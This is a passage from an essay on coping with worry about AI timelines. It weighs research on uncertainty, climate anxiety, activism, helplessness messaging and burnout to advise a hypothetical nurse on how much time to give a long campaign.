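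Some people do suffer. One person who replied to the forum question *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis, with added uncertainty and isolation. Antidepressants helped. The writer still saves for retirement, but spends more freely, throws more parties for loved ones, and donates only to work that reduces existential risk. The writer had also moved into an AI career, which probably gave them more influence over the outcome than most people have, but they were evidently still distressed.

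The comparison with a diagnosis is useful because psychologists have followed people who received one they could do nothing about. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins et al., 1992) tracked 135 Canadians at risk of the disease, which had no cure. Some learned that they probably carried the gene and some that they probably didn't, while others remained uncertain because they declined the test or it gave no clear answer. A year later, the people who had received bad news were less depressed and had greater well-being than those who were still uncertain.

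These people had chosen to be tested and had received counselling, so others might take the news worse. But facing a terrible future they couldn't control made them no more miserable than not knowing. That fits what young readers told Barak, that their problem was mainly uncertainty. The nurse can't resolve her uncertainty this way, though, because no test can settle when powerful AI will come or what it will do.

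Research on climate anxiety comes closer to her situation, since climate change is also a large collective danger that no individual can do much about. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman et al., 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45 percent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Those who thought their governments were failing them tended to be more distressed. Feeling abandoned might cause distress, as Legacy Branch would expect, but distressed people might also judge their governments more harshly.

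In *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (2022), Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 284 students aged 18 to 35 to see whether taking action helps. Students whose climate anxiety interfered with their thinking and feelings had more symptoms of depression, but this link was weaker among those who took part in collective action, such as joining a campaign group. Individual action, such as recycling, made no such difference. Neither kind of action weakened the link between climate anxiety and symptoms of general anxiety.

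This result is awkward for Legacy Branch, because a student at a march has almost no more influence over the world's climate than one who recycles at home. If collective action protects people, it may do so because they have company or feel that somebody is trying, rather than because any of them has much influence. The campaign might then be good for the nurse even if she changes nothing. However, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so the result may simply reflect that depressed students were less able to get to meetings.

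In *Some Benefits of Being an Activist*, Klar and Kasser (2009) tried to separate cause from correlation. They first surveyed college students, then a national sample of activists and a matched comparison group. In both surveys, people who were more involved in activism reported greater well-being. But happier people may be more likely to become activists, and a survey of current activists misses those who quit because activism made them unhappy.

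Klar and Kasser also ran an experiment. Some students wrote to the people who ran their college cafeteria about the ethics of its food, for example to ask for fair-trade products. Others asked for tastier meals, and a third group wrote nothing. Most measures of well-being barely differed between the groups, but the first group felt more alive and energetic than the second. This is some evidence of a real effect, but the effect was small and was measured right after a task that took minutes. A ten-year campaign about human extinction could easily feel different.

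Caring about a danger without being able to influence it probably often brings some anxiety, but none of this evidence supports the claim that it brings *only* anxiety and burnout. Most of the evidence is about climate change, which develops over decades and has a mass movement that worried people can join, so the findings may not fully apply to a danger from AI that some forecasters expect within a few years.

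### What hopelessness does to effort

Telling people they have no influence might calm them, but it can also make them stop trying. *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior* (Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum, 2017) describes two experiments in which some people read that individual actions make no meaningful difference to the climate, while others read that they do. In the first experiment, people who read the discouraging message were less inclined to see saving energy as a moral matter and less willing to do it. In the second, those who read it reported using more energy over the following week.

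These were experiments, so the message itself probably caused the difference. They measured small, self-reported habits over a short time. They also don't show that the discouraged readers were wrong, since turning down one thermostat has very little effect on the climate. But the same message would also reach people with leverage. If a Senate aide read Legacy Branch's essay on a bad day, she might wrongly count herself among the powerless majority and put less effort into the definition she was drafting.

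A belief in one's own importance can do damage too. *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists* (Chen and Gorski, 2015) draws on interviews with activists who had burned out. Many described a culture of martyrdom in their movements, where people treated rest as a lack of commitment and hardly talked about burnout. Some left activism altogether. Because everyone interviewed had burned out, the study can't show how common such experiences are or whether more rest would have kept these activists going. But the interviews suggest that workload and the guilt around it matter, as well as the chance of success.

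If the nurse gave the campaign both her free evenings and quit from exhaustion after 18 months, she would have put in about 156 evenings. If she gave it one evening a week, kept the other for choir, and lasted the full ten years, she would put in 520. Even if AI ended the campaign after four years, she would have put in 208 at that rate. Giving up choir would let her do more only if the campaign had less than about three years left, or if a few months mattered far more than the rest, such as those before a vote. In the second case, she could miss some rehearsals and go back afterwards.
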